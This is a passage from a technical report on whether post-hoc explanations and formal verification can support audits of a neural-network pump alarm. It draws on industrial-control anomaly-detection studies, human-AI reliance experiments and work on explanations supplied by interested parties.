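Both versions give 0 at 6 bar and 1.1 at 9.2 bar. The score at 02:10 is therefore still 1.4, and with the daytime baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients still give pressure 1.1 and flow 0.3. The auditor would receive the same chart for both networks, but they behave very differently near the actual reading. In the original, a lower pressure reduces the score, and at 8.4 bar the pump keeps running. In the altered network, the score at 8.4 bar is higher, at 1.7, and the pump keeps running only at 7.7 bar or less. The altered score also falls as the pressure rises above 9.2 bar, and is back to 1 at 9.6 bar. The network would then leave the pump on when the main was in greater danger, breaching the contract that requires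 a stop above 9 bar.

Completeness fixes only the total change in the model's output between the baseline and the actual reading, and a flexible model's output can vary in any way between them. Linearity lets someone change how the model responds to one input without changing the attributions of the others. If the method averages over many baselines, the altered model must also match an average, which a sufficiently flexible model can do.

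The theorem shows that a SHAP attribution alone cannot rule out a badly behaved network. An auditor who also knows, for example, that the score never falls as the pressure rises can rule out the altered network and learn more from the same chart. The provider could build the network to have that property, or someone could prove that it does.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) starts from nearly the opposite assumption and reaches a different impossibility result. It considers very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and shows that a separate score for each input cannot represent them. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. For the alarm that needs both signals, a single score for "flow and pressure together" would describe the rule better than giving each signal half the credit.

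Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user wants to find out. Running the model repeatedly to answer that question can then outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the pump case, the auditor wants to know whether the network would have stopped the pump at the true pressure. One run at 6.2 bar and 60 litres a second gives 0.3, so the network would not have stopped it. A series of runs from 6 to 10 bar would also have exposed the altered network. If the weights are secret, the provider can run the network for the auditor and prove each score cryptographically, as it did for the original score of 1.4.

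Repeated runs become harder to plan as the number of sensors grows. Ten values for each of 12 sensors make a trillion combinations, so the auditor has to know roughly which ones to test.

### Attributions for a narrow question

Defenders of attributions can argue that they are useful for a narrow question if the user fixes the baseline beforehand, while conceding that no chart explains a model in general. For the pump, the user might ask how much each sensor added to the score, compared with normal readings for that hour of the night. The attribution assigns 1.1 to pressure and nothing to flow. The auditor can test this by replacing the outlet pressure reading with its baseline value, 6.2 bar, and checking that the score drops by 1.1. A technician can also use the attribution to decide which of a dozen instruments to inspect first.

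For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The fault was not visible in the accuracy figure, but the explanation was enough to raise suspicion, even without exact weights. Running the program again without the headers could confirm it.

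A water utility could do the equivalent by computing attributions for a few thousand past readings before connecting the network to the motor. If the outlet gauge alone accounted for most of the high scores, the engineers would know to add a second gauge. They could confirm the weakness by raising that gauge's reading by 3 bar in ordinary night-time data and counting how often the network stopped the pump.

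The defence depends on someone fixing, before seeing the result, the question, the baseline, the method and its settings, and a test that the explanation could fail. LIME and SHAP don't enforce this. The utility could write these choices into the purchase contract and use typical readings for each hour from its historian as the baseline. A screen built that way would have shown the night operator at 02:10 that the flow was ordinary and that the whole rise in the score came from one gauge.

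## Explanations tested on water and chemical plant data

The provider's chart attributed most of the March score to the outlet gauge, and a technician found that the gauge was faulty. Without that check, the auditor would not know that the chart pointed to the right instrument. After most alarms, nobody establishes the cause for certain, so nobody can tell how often such charts are right. To find out, researchers at test plants falsify a sensor or take over a valve, record how the plant reacts, and see whether an attribution for the alarm points to the part they tampered with.

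### Test plants with known causes

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a working, scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore. It has six stages and 51 sensors and actuators, and data from them is recorded every second. WADI is a water distribution plant of similar design. The public dataset from each plant contains one recording of normal operation and another in which staff staged a series of attacks, for example by holding a sensor's reading at a false value. Labels give the start and end of each attack and the parts involved. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant, so researchers can use it to test faults that would be dangerous in a real one.

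Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) used all three datasets in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (ICS stands for industrial control system). They took 47 attacks from the two water datasets. Some attacks changed several parts at once, which made 67 separate manipulations. They added 89 simulated manipulations, each of which moved a single sensor or actuator between two and five standard deviations from its normal average.

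The researchers trained five anomaly detectors on data from normal running. Three were neural networks: a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM. They used the last 50 readings from every part of the plant to predict the next ones, and raised an alarm when the total prediction error passed a threshold. The other two, PASAD and an autoregressive model, were statistical methods that follow each part separately.

The simplest way to explain such an alarm is to list the parts in order of prediction error. For the attacks that each detector caught, this worked as follows:

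| Detector | Tampered part ranked first | Tampered part in top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

The average rank is the tampered part's position in the list divided by the number of parts. Lower is better, and a random order would score about 0.5. In a plant with 51 parts, a score of 0.141 means roughly seventh place. Earlier work reported more promising results, but on much less evidence. Fung and colleagues cite one evaluation that located eight of ten attacks on SWaT and another that tried only two attacks.

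They also adapted eight attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simple counterfactual method. To choose among them, they first ran an easier test. They altered only one input to a neural network, so that the alteration was the only source of error. For the CNN on SWaT, ranking the inputs by raw error placed the altered one 16th on average. SHAP and the saliency map, which multiplies each reading by the gradient of the error, both ranked it between second and third. LEMNA, which fits a mixture of simple formulas and was designed for security software, ranked it about fourth. Integrated gradients did worse than the saliency map, perhaps because no single baseline represents a plant's normal behaviour.

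The order reversed on the recorded attacks, where raw errors did better than the three best methods for every neural network. Those methods, applied when each alarm sounded, had average ranks between 0.193 and 0.257. Methods that could find an altered input to the model often failed to find an altered sensor in the plant.

### When the explanation is computed

One reason is timing. In one SWaT attack, the staff falsified the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to set off the GRU detector. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted and their errors had added up. By then, the tampered sensor was only one of many with abnormal readings.

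An early alarm causes the opposite problem. Of the 103 attacks the CNN detected, it detected 52 within the first 50 seconds, when its window of 50 readings still included normal ones from before the attack. It detected another 41 after 100 seconds or more, and only ten between those times, when attributions were usually best.

When Fung and colleagues instead chose the window that began exactly with the attack, LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN and from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU. LEMNA then beat raw errors on all three neural networks. Control room operators don't know when an attack began, so these results are closer to a best case than to what they should expect. An auditor who arrives later has an advantage, because the plant's data historian stores readings from before and after the alarm, which lets the auditor compute attributions for several moments. LEMNA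 also worked on attacks that the detector had missed. Its average rank for the CNN was 0.106 on those, about the same as on detected attacks, while the rank from raw errors doubled to 0.334.

The same precaution would apply to the March stop. The 02:10 chart described the readings that stopped the pump, but a chart computed from the 02:20 readings would mostly have described the effects of the stop, such as a main with no flow.

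### A faithful explanation of the wrong part

These failures can occur even when the attribution is right about the detector. *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on SWaT's first tank in which the attacker fixes the level sensor's reading at a low value. The controller therefore keeps the inflow pump running, and the tank overflows while the operator's screen looks normal.

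Suppose a detector's prediction errors at that moment are 0.5 for the level sensor, 3 for a flow meter downstream and 2 for a pressure gauge. The total of 5.5 exceeds the alarm threshold of 5. An attribution that gives the flow meter the largest share is correct, and it would pass a deletion test, since replacing the flow reading with a normal one would cancel the alarm. But the flow meter is working properly, so a crew sent to inspect it would find no fault, and the water would keep rising.

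A plant's controllers spread disturbances by reacting to them, so how unusual each reading looks to a detector depends as much on those reactions as on the original fault. This probably explains why the two statistical detectors did worst. They track each part separately, so they can't account for a pump responding correctly to a false level reading. The usual way of adapting LIME, SHAP and LEMNA to these detectors adds to the problem. These methods need a single output to explain, so Fung and colleagues followed earlier researchers in using the prediction for whichever part had the largest error. If that part is only reacting to a fault elsewhere, the methods explain the wrong prediction.

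An auditor therefore has to check separately whether the flow meter drove the alarm and whether the meter is faulty. Anyone who can run the detector can do the first check, but the second requires knowledge of the control logic or a visit to the plant with a second instrument.

### Parts and faults that are hard to locate

The type of part also matters. With the window set to begin with the attack, and with missed attacks included, the average ranks for the CNN were:

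| Tampered part | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.085 |
| Actuator with a continuous setting | 0.306 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| On/off actuator | 0.330 | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

Every method had trouble with on/off parts such as valves and pumps. Fung and colleagues suggest this is because the methods treat "open" and "closed" as numbers on a continuous scale, so their calculations include states such as a valve 40% of the way between the two. Water plants have many on/off parts, and these parts are often what an investigator most wants to know about.

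LEMNA's good averages also depend heavily on easy cases. More than half of the 156 manipulations were simulated and changed a single part. LEMNA's average rank for the CNN was 0.070 for single changes but 0.252 for attacks that changed several parts at once, as some did in the water plants. Smaller manipulations were harder to locate with every method.

One of Fung and colleagues' smaller experiments resembles the pump case. Most attacks in the public datasets replace a reading with a fixed value, but a miscalibrated gauge still follows the true pressure, with some error. The experiment simulated this by adding a constant to a sensor's reading. The CNN took 694 seconds on average to detect the change, against 200 for a fixed value, and LEMNA's average rank worsened from 0.117 to 0.423. For an error that grew steadily, as in a drifting gauge, the rank was 0.551, no better than a random order.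 Ranking by raw errors gave much better results, at 0.140 and 0.147. These averages come from only five cases that all three networks detected, so the exact figures mean little. They still suggest that ordinary instrument faults may be harder to trace than the staged attacks researchers usually test on.

### Combining methods

Raw errors did better on sensors and the attribution methods did better on actuators, so Fung and colleagues averaged the scores from raw errors, the saliency map and LEMNA, giving the last two extra weight for actuators. On average the combination beat each of its parts, whether or not the start of the attack was known. In the realistic setting it worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, with the extra weight set at 2.5.

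They chose that weight using the same attacks on which they measured the gain, so another plant might gain less. For the CNN, though, the best weight fell between 1.5 and 3.25 in all six combinations of dataset and timing, and each time it beat a plain average. Some extra weight for actuators therefore seems to help generally, even if the ideal amount varies. The drawback for an audit is that the combination adds up three different quantities, so it no longer describes exactly what the detector computed. It is better understood as a list of places for technicians to search than as an explanation of the alarm.

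### Later methods on the same plant

Researchers have since designed methods for readings that arrive over time. One is *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025), which calculates Shapley values for groups of readings instead of single ones. The study's detector takes 69 inputs over ten seconds, or 690 numbers. Ordinary SHAP estimates a share for each number and then adds up the shares for each sensor. ShaTS groups each sensor's numbers first and estimates one share per group. This gives 44 shares for the active sensors and actuators, or six if the numbers are grouped by plant stage.

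The detector caught 21 attacks on SWaT. According to the paper's text, ShaTS gave the highest share to a tampered part in 14 of them and SHAP in six, though its attack-by-attack table supports only 13 and five. ShaTS identified the right stage of the plant in 19 attacks and SHAP in eight. Attack 31 tampered with a tank level sensor in stage four, where the plant removes chlorine. ShaTS ranked that sensor and that stage first. SHAP ranked a flow meter in stage one first, and gave stage one 31% of the total and stage four less than 17%. A crew that followed SHAP would have gone to the raw water tank. But in attack 34, on a pump in stage one, SHAP picked the right stage and ShaTS picked stage four.

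Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested their own method on 21 attacks at one plant, using a detector they had trained on labelled attacks. A utility has few or no labelled attacks to train on. They also cut the training and test data from the same stretches of recording, so the detector had often been trained on an earlier part of the attack it was tested on. The comparison with SHAP is still informative because both methods explained the same detector, but the success rates could be lower elsewhere.

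*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, April 2026) compared explanation methods on detectors trained only on normal data, measuring what share of the tampered parts each method ranked in its top three. With the paper's main detector, SHAP found 5.5%, about what three random picks out of 51 would find. ShaTS found 39.3%, and the paper's own method found 53.7%. Two methods that try to work out cause and effect from the data found none.

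Their method changes the baseline. To judge one sensor, it searches the normal recordings for the three moments when all the other sensors looked most like they do now, and substitutes this sensor's readings from those moments. In the pump example, this would mean comparing the flow at 02:10 with the flow on other nights instead of during the day. The method avoids impossible combinations of readings, but if the disturbance has already changed the other sensors, no normal moment will fit well. That may partly explain why it still misses nearly half of the tampered parts. The three methods ranked in the same order for all five types of detector tested. Mishra and colleagues both designed the best-performing method and ran the comparison, so an independent test would carry more weight.

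In July, Evangelatos and colleagues reported almost perfect results on SWaT for a method of locating faults in a plant. It uses the plant's layout and control logic to model which parts normally vary together, then scores each part by its effect on how abnormal the whole plant looks. When they included enough of the plant's variables, the top-ranked part was the right one every time. The only rival they tested, GNNExplainer, scored close to zero, but it was designed to explain the predictions of a trained network, not to find faults in a plant. They also state that their scores do not recover the direction of cause and effect, which engineers who know the control logic must supply. The method could help an auditor locate a fault, but because it does not explain a detector, it cannot show why a particular one raised an alarm.

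### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An imperfect list may still be useful to someone who knows the plant. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who operate or secure control systems to rate hypothetical lists from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5. A list of ten parts scored 4.29 if it missed the cause 5% of the time, 2.86 if it missed it 20% of the time, and 1.57 at 40%. The combined method's miss rate on SWaT was roughly 20%. A list of all 34 parts in the example, which could never miss the cause, scored only 2.43. The respondents generally preferred a longer list with fewer misses to a short one with more. Several complained that false alarms already sent them on fruitless searches. Seven people's opinions of hypothetical lists can't establish whether a list would have changed anyone's decision.

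Controlled experiments on that question come mainly from other fields, and their results are mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI system working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of them did better alone. Explanations of the system's output made no significant difference.

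In the experiment closest to the pump case, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*) gave 457 doctors and other clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily have been chance. The heatmaps gave the clinicians evidence that the model was bad, but they mostly failed to use it.

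Explanations can help more when they take little effort to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. The explanation helped much less when checking it took about as much work as solving the maze.

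Explanations can also do harm. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's whole formula were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to look at.

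The maze results suggest that the screen at 02:10 should have shown the night operator something quick to check, such as a second gauge's reading, instead of a bar chart of a dozen sensors that takes expertise to question. However, tasks involving mazes and apartment prices are unlike a night shift at a water utility, where an operator may see many alarms and be blamed for ignoring a real one.

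## Explanations supplied by the party under audit

In the test-plant experiments, the people who computed the attributions wanted to find the falsified sensor. The regulator's auditor can't assume that the party supplying the explanation has the same aim. After the March stop, the utility may face compensation claims and the provider may lose a customer, and one of them will choose the explanation that goes into the file. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such a conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for holding anyone to account.

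They call a setting cooperative if everyone wants the explanation to be as useful as possible, as when developers debug their own model. A setting is adversarial if the party that explains and the party that receives the explanation have opposed interests. Their usual example is a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants grounds to contest the refusal, so the bank has a reason to give an explanation that contains none. The argument goes on like this:

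1. The explaining party chooses the method, its settings, the data used for comparison and the model itself.
2. Different choices give different explanations of the same decision, and many of these choices are defensible.
3. For a complicated model, there is no agreed true reason that would prove a defensible explanation wrong.
4. The explaining party can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and the recipient cannot refute it.

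### Who wants what in the pump case

Bordt and colleagues treat the company that builds a system and the company that uses it as one party because their interests typically align. In the pump case, those interests align only until something goes wrong. After the stop, the provider would like to blame the gauge, which it can say the utility should have calibrated, and the utility would like to blame the network. The auditor may then receive two conflicting explanations, which is better than receiving one because each company has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's account.

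They also share some interests. Both would prefer a finding that nobody could have foreseen the stop, and neither is likely to volunteer that it never asked for a second gauge.

The same chart can serve a cooperative or an adversarial purpose, depending on when the utility's engineers compute it. Before connecting the network to the motor, they would want the chart to reveal weaknesses, but by the time an auditor arrives, they may have legal reasons to hide them.

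### Two correct charts

Suppose the gauge had already failed by the previous afternoon. The true pressure was then 6 bar, the gauge showed 9.0, and the flow was 80 litres a second. The score was exactly 1, which is not above the threshold, so the pump kept running. The two companies could now file these Shapley values for the stop at 02:10:

| Filed by | Baseline | Pressure's share | Flow's share |
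|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 6.2 bar, 60 litres a second (normal for that hour) | +1.1 | 0 |
| Utility | 9.0 bar, 80 litres a second (the previous afternoon) | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Both charts are correct, but the provider's points to the gauge, while the utility's suggests that the network mistook ordinary night-time flow for a danger. The utility's baseline contains the same 3-bar error as the reading at 02:10, so the error cancels out of the comparison. The baseline still sounds sensible, because it is a recent reading at which the pump ran normally.

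This example needed only two inputs, and more inputs allow more explanations to choose from. On a credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. They trained two models to predict the progression of diabetes. The models agreed on 94% of cases, but their SHAP charts could differ even where the predictions agreed. In another test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second. A provider could therefore train several equally accurate networks and sell the one with the most convenient explanations, long before any incident.

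These demonstrations used small public datasets, and they don't show how often companies exploit this freedom. Researchers have also shown that an explanation can look acceptable even when the model made the decision on other grounds.

### Whether anything can refute a chart

The third step, that no agreed truth exists, is only partly true for the pump. Everyone can read the two-neuron formula, so nobody disputes what the network computed. The auditor can also reject a chart whose numbers don't follow from its stated baseline, but the utility's chart is accurate, so the auditor cannot reject it as false.

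An infrastructure auditor can check a sensor against a second gauge, whereas the loan applicant cannot measure whether she would have repaid. The second gauge will show that the outlet sensor reads 3 bar too high, regardless of the charts. But somebody has to think of checking the gauge, and the auditor will find little reason to in the utility's chart.

Bordt and colleagues point out that an explanation method can refer only to what the model receives. If a medical model receives a patient's age and blood pressure but not smoking habits, its explanation may give age as the reason for a disease that smoking caused. Similarly, no chart of the pump network can show the missed calibration or the draining tank, even when everyone is honest.

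*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that nobody can use post-hoc explanations to contest a decision, because the explanations have no formal relationship to the process that produced it. This seems too strong, since exact Shapley values follow from the model's outputs by a fixed formula, and anyone who can run the pump network can check in one run that it leaves the pump on at 8.4 bar. The objection about who chooses the explanation is harder to answer.

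*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends such explanations against critics who find them shallow or misleading. But Bordt and colleagues count medicine as partly cooperative, since a company that sells a diagnostic tool wants doctors to use it well. The defence may therefore not carry over from hospitals to accident inquiries.

### BSI's warning

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which helped write *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, has reached a similar view. Its January white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but questions whether the methods can be used securely and reliably in assessment procedures and consumer protection. The problems include disagreement between methods and explanations that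 are easy to manipulate, according to *BSI* (2025), a notice from the German industry network Silicon Saxony.

One of the white paper's stated goals is to alert experts on the committees working out how to apply the AI Act in practice. They are a sensible audience because, if a technical standard let a provider meet the Act's transparency duty with any correctly computed SHAP chart, both charts of the March stop would pass.

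BSI has since issued more general test criteria. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) describes two sets, one for federal bodies and one for the financial sector. The financial set has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including robustness, transparency and traceability, according to d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. A water utility could borrow from either set, but both are for other sectors.

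Some newer proposals still rely on post-hoc explanations. *SCITUS* (2026), a research proposal for adapting NIST's risk framework to Canadian law, sorts systems into four levels. At the third, providers may use opaque models with "validated" post-hoc explanations. At the fourth, it strongly favors models that people can read directly, but accepts an opaque one if rigorous validation, including studies with human users, confirms that the explanations are useful. Such validation would catch a chart that misdescribes the network, but it might not catch the utility's chart, which describes the network correctly but uses an unhelpful baseline.

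### Taking the choice away from the provider

The purchase contract could fix the explanation method and an hourly baseline. If the baseline readings came from the month after the gauge's last calibration, this would rule out the utility's chart. However, a provider that knows the agreed method could still choose a network that produces convenient charts under it. A cryptographic commitment stops the provider from swapping networks after an incident, but not from choosing such a network beforehand.

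The auditor could instead compute the explanations, but Bordt and colleagues think this makes explanations redundant. The auditor has to be able to run the model on chosen inputs even to check that a supplied explanation has anything to do with the model. An auditor who can do that should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly.

This advice works well in the pump case. The auditor could take 1,000 ordinary readings from the data historian, shift each of the dozen sensors in turn by a plausible error, and count the needless stops. A small network can finish these 12,000 runs in well under a second. The result would show that one bad gauge can stop the pump, and nobody would have to agree on a baseline. The auditor should choose the readings and keep them secret until the test, so the provider cannot prepare the network for them.

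Bordt and colleagues concede that such tests may resemble some explanation methods, but say the important point is who designs and runs them. This narrows their disagreement with people who defend attributions. An auditor may still compute a SHAP chart to decide which sensors to test first. Bordt and colleagues also leave open how many legal requirements an auditor can check just by running the model.

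### How many test runs explanations save

An auditor might accept supplied explanations despite the conflict of interest if they greatly reduced the number of runs an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how large that reduction can be. In its setup, the auditor sends inputs to the company that holds the model and receives a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether one feature of the input, such as the pump house temperature, can ever change the decision.

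Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of readings that differ only in temperature. If 1% of all such pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% do, it takes about 3,000.

With counterfactuals, one query is enough if the model is a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose a simple alarm stops the pump when

3 × p − 4 × Q + 0 × T > 1.1

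where p is the pressure in bar, Q the flow in tens of litres a second and T the temperature. At 9.2 bar and 60 litres a second, the sum is 3.6. The nearest reading that keeps the pump running is 8.9 bar and 64 litres a second, at the same temperature. The shortest way to the other side of a flat boundary is always at right angles to it, so the changes in the inputs are proportional to the weights: here −0.3 and +0.4, for weights of 3 and −4. Temperature didn't change, so its weight is zero and it never matters.

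The one-query rule fails for the pump network because the network is not a weighted sum. The network stops the pump at 9.2 bar and 80 litres a second, and the nearest reading that keeps it running is 9.0 bar at the same flow. An auditor who applied the rule would conclude that flow never matters. But flow matters at 8.6 bar, where the network stops the pump at 60 litres a second and leaves it running at 80.

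Yadav and colleagues also studied anchors, which are explanations that give a region around the input where the decision always or nearly always stays the same. In the worst case, anchors save the auditor almost no queries. Suppose the auditor asks about 9.2 bar by day and the company answers that the pump stops at any pressure from 9.2 bar up. The answer is true but doesn't help the auditor locate the threshold at 9 bar. In their experiments, typical anchors, which were boxes of a fixed size, did much better. On census data about incomes, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the model's weights at least as accurately. Yadav and colleagues consider the worst case too pessimistic, but it may be realistic with a hostile provider, who can choose the least helpful true anchor every time.

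The savings were larger for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. The explanation was the path of questions that led to the decision. For an income tree with 1,158 nodes, the auditor needed ten queries on average to discover that the model used gender, compared with 160 by random testing. For a credit tree with 1,030 nodes, the figures were 54 and 905. These figures are for finding a dependence that exists, and ruling one out can take as many queries as the tree has nodes. A path also discloses part of the model itself, so it reveals more about the model than a bar chart does.

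All these results assume that the company answers truthfully. If it answers every query using a model other than the one being audited, the auditor cannot tell from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest handing the model to a trusted third party, though a cryptographic proof of each answer would also work. If the decisions are true and only the explanations are false, checking the explanations can take more work than they save. By Yadav and colleagues' formula, estimating an anchor's reliability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 samples, compared with the 300 pairs needed for a direct test of a 1% effect. They conclude that when dishonesty is likely, it is better to audit without explanations than to rely on anchors and verify them.

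The auditor can't avoid this problem by computing the counterfactuals itself, because finding the nearest reading with a different decision takes many runs. In the one-query result, the company does that search. The auditor therefore saves runs only if it trusts the company or has the weights, and with the weights the number of runs hardly matters.

### What the weights and the training data add

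| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run chosen readings, including faulty ones, and count needless stops | What the network does with readings that nobody tried |
| Weights as well | Test in private without limit, compute gradients, search for the nearest reading that changes the decision | Why the network learned to behave this way |
| Code, training data and documents as well | See which faults the training examples left out, retrain the network with other settings | Whether the documents are complete |

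The weights are useful because they show where to test. The altered pump network described earlier had an extra neuron and produced the same chart as the original. At a fixed flow, its score plotted against pressure is made up of straight segments, and the slope changes only where a neuron switches on, at 7 and 8.65 bar. An auditor who has the weights can run the network at 6, 7, 8.65 and 10 bar and know the score at every pressure in between. An auditor who can only query the network could test a hundred pressures and still not rule out another bend between two of them.

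Training data and documents can point to a cause that the provider can fix, such as a lack of training examples with faulty sensors. Bordt and colleagues agree that an examiner with this much access could run powerful tests. They doubt that the tests would settle which explanation is correct, since the examiner would still have no grounds to reject a design that performs well and happens to produce charts that suit the provider. They also warn that an examiner may lack the staff to retrace the work of a large development team. This staffing problem is smaller for a pump network with a few thousand weights, which an auditor could probably retrain in minutes, than for a control-room assistant.

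A provider that wants to keep its weights secret could disclose a property of the network instead. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines when this helps. The analysis starts with all the models the auditor considers possible, keeps those that give the observed output, and then keeps only those that would also give the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if this last step makes the remaining family of models less flexible. The paper measures flexibility by how well the models in a family can fit labels assigned at random (the Rademacher complexity).

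By this measure, a gradient or an ordinary counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function (a smooth curve or surface, however sharply it bends). SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Collecting more explanations of the same kind doesn't help. These explanations become informative once the auditor knows that the model is simple in the right way, for instance that the tree is shallow or that the gradient is limited and changes slowly. An explanation can also be informative without such knowledge if it covers a whole region, such as an anchor with no exceptions or a counterfactual with a guarantee that no closer input changes the decision. Günther and colleagues note that the counterfactual software used in practice never gives that guarantee.

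They find it hard to imagine that current post-hoc explanations could be appropriate for audits or under the AI Act. Their measure is demanding, though. It requires an explanation to reduce the flexibility of the whole family of possible models, and an auditor sometimes needs only one fact, such as the score at the true pressure. They also leave open how simple a model has to be before its explanations are useful in practice.

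An auditor could easily use a disclosed limit on how much the pump's score changes with pressure. At 6.2 bar and 60 litres a second, the score is 0.3, but that run covers only one reading. If the score never changes by more than 0.5 per bar, it cannot pass 1 until the pressure has moved by more than 1.4 bar. The network must therefore leave the pump running at every pressure from 4.8 to 7.6 bar at that flow. The limit needs a proof, because an auditor who takes the provider's word for it is again relying on an interested party.

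## Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification can prove a limit on how much the pump's score changes with pressure. A user specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network meets the condition everywhere in that region, including for untested readings.

For the pump contract, the region contains every combination of a measured pressure above 9 bar, up to the gauge's limit of 16, and a flow from 0 to 100 litres a second. The condition is a score above 1. The verifier may prove that the condition holds throughout the region, find a counterexample (readings in the region that break the condition), or run out of time, in which case the auditor learns nothing. The two-neuron network passes, but the altered network fails even though it had the same attribution chart. One counterexample is 10 bar at 80 litres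 a second, where the altered network's score is only 0.3 and the pump keeps running.

An auditor can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof covers infinitely many inputs, so the auditor needs some idea of how verifiers produce proofs.

### Three ways to bound an output

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. They could be two sensor readings scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network computes

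y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

and the specification requires y to be at least 0.2. The cheapest method, interval bounds, works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron in turn:

1. x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged.
2. x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU turns it into something between 0 and 0.2.
3. y is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

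This is true, but it doesn't prove the specification. The bound combines the lowest value of the first neuron, which occurs when both inputs are 0.4, with the highest value of the second, which occurs when x1 is 0.6, but x1 can't have both values at once. Interval bounds don't account for neurons sharing inputs, and in a deep network the error can grow with every layer.

Linear bounds keep x1 and x2 in the formulas for longer. The verifier replaces the troublesome ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it. If z is the number going into a ReLU, and it can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

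ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) ÷ (u − l)

Here l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 0.5 × (x1 − x2) + 0.1. Putting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ 0.5 × x1 + 1.5 × x2 − 0.6

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, and there it equals 0.2. The proof succeeds with nothing to spare.

The exact method splits the region by whether the ReLU is on or off. If x1 is at most x2, the second neuron gives zero and y is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. If x1 is larger, y simplifies to 2 × x2 − 0.5, which is also at least 0.3. So the property holds in both cases, and 0.3 is the true minimum. If the specification had required y to be at least 0.25, the linear bound would have failed, but the split would still have proved the property. If the required minimum had been 0.35, the verifier could have returned x1 = x2 = 0.4 as a counterexample.

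The best current verifiers combine these methods. They compute linear bounds, split a neuron's input range if the bounds are too loose, and repeat on each part, a procedure called branch and bound. The first neuron in the example needed no split because its input was positive throughout the region. The same verifiers can prove statements about explanations, for example, that a few readings alone guarantee a stop.

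### Why exact verification can take too long

Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with n ReLU neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find a choice of true and false that satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute whether this clause holds:

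clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

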